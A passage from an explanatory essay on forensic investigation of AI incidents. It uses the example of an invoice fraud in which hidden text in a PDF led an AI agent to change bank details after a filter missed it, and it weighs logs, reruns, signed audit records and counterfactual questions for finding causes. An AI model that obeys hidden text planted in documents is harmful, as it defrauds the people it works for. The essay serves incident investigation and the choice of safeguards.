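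*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) examines one incident at three levels of access and finds that each level supports different conclusions. An investigator may be able to examine the model itself, only the logs of its use, or only its inputs and outputs. The claims about the invoice fraud also need different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that could settle it | Could an outsider settle it from press reports? |
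|---|---|---|
| The hidden text reached the agent before it changed the bank details | Activity log with timestamps | Rarely |
| The agent would not have made the change without the text | Repeated reruns with and without it | No |
| A filter examined the PDF and missed the text | The filter's own log | No |
| The clerk relied on the false note | An interview soon afterwards; a log of what the clerk opened | Only if the clerk spoke publicly |
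| A rule about phone calls would have prevented the loss | How often staff follow similar rules | No |

Logs can show the order of events and, together with reruns, can settle many claims about the agent. They are less helpful for the last two rows, which concern people.

Hindsight is a different problem because it affects which causes an investigator considers. Anyone who knows that the payment was fraudulent will see the clerk's trust in the note as an obvious mistake. If the clerk had approved 300 payments based on such notes and 298 were genuine, the approval looks much more reasonable. Investigators can make this comparison if the company also keeps logs of ordinary payments. The same comparison matters for automated labels. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a study of failures in multi-agent systems, which found that verification failures were also frequent in successful runs. A condition that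 is equally common in successes and failures is a weak candidate for a cause, although it may still matter when combined with something rarer.

Disputes over blame are harder to resolve. After the fraud, the property company might accuse the agent's supplier of selling an unsafe product, and the supplier might reply that the company granted needless permissions. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposed auditing system for groups of agents, assumes that the parties have legal interests and that someone may tamper with the record, so it relies on digitally signed commands. Signed logs could show who granted the permission and when, but not how to divide responsibility, which depends on contracts, law and what each side could reasonably have expected. The record can at least include both parties' proposed links, with the evidence for each, for a court or an insurer to judge.

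Causal records are also difficult to combine. One investigator may describe the fraud in six events and another in sixty, so simply adding their graphs together would be meaningless. Logs don't help with this, but asking the same few questions about every incident would. The investigator could use the causal record to answer yes, no or unknown to whether removing a particular cause would have prevented the harm. Suppose a company has had 40 leaks, of which 30 are labelled "prompt injection". The answers might show that blocking the hostile text would have prevented 22 of the 40 leaks, and closing the outbound channel 36. These counts overlap, as labels do, but they bear directly on which safeguard to choose.

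Causal records take too long to make for every incident to have one. The experts that In and colleagues hired needed about 31 minutes for a log of 33 steps. At that pace, reading the 1,881 actions in the Mythos 5 run once would take about 29 hours. For a small loss with a familiar pattern, a few labels on separate axes will usually be enough. A causal record is worth the time when the harm is serious, when a safeguard failed unexpectedly, or when the company is about to spend heavily on a repair and the labels are consistent with several different ones.
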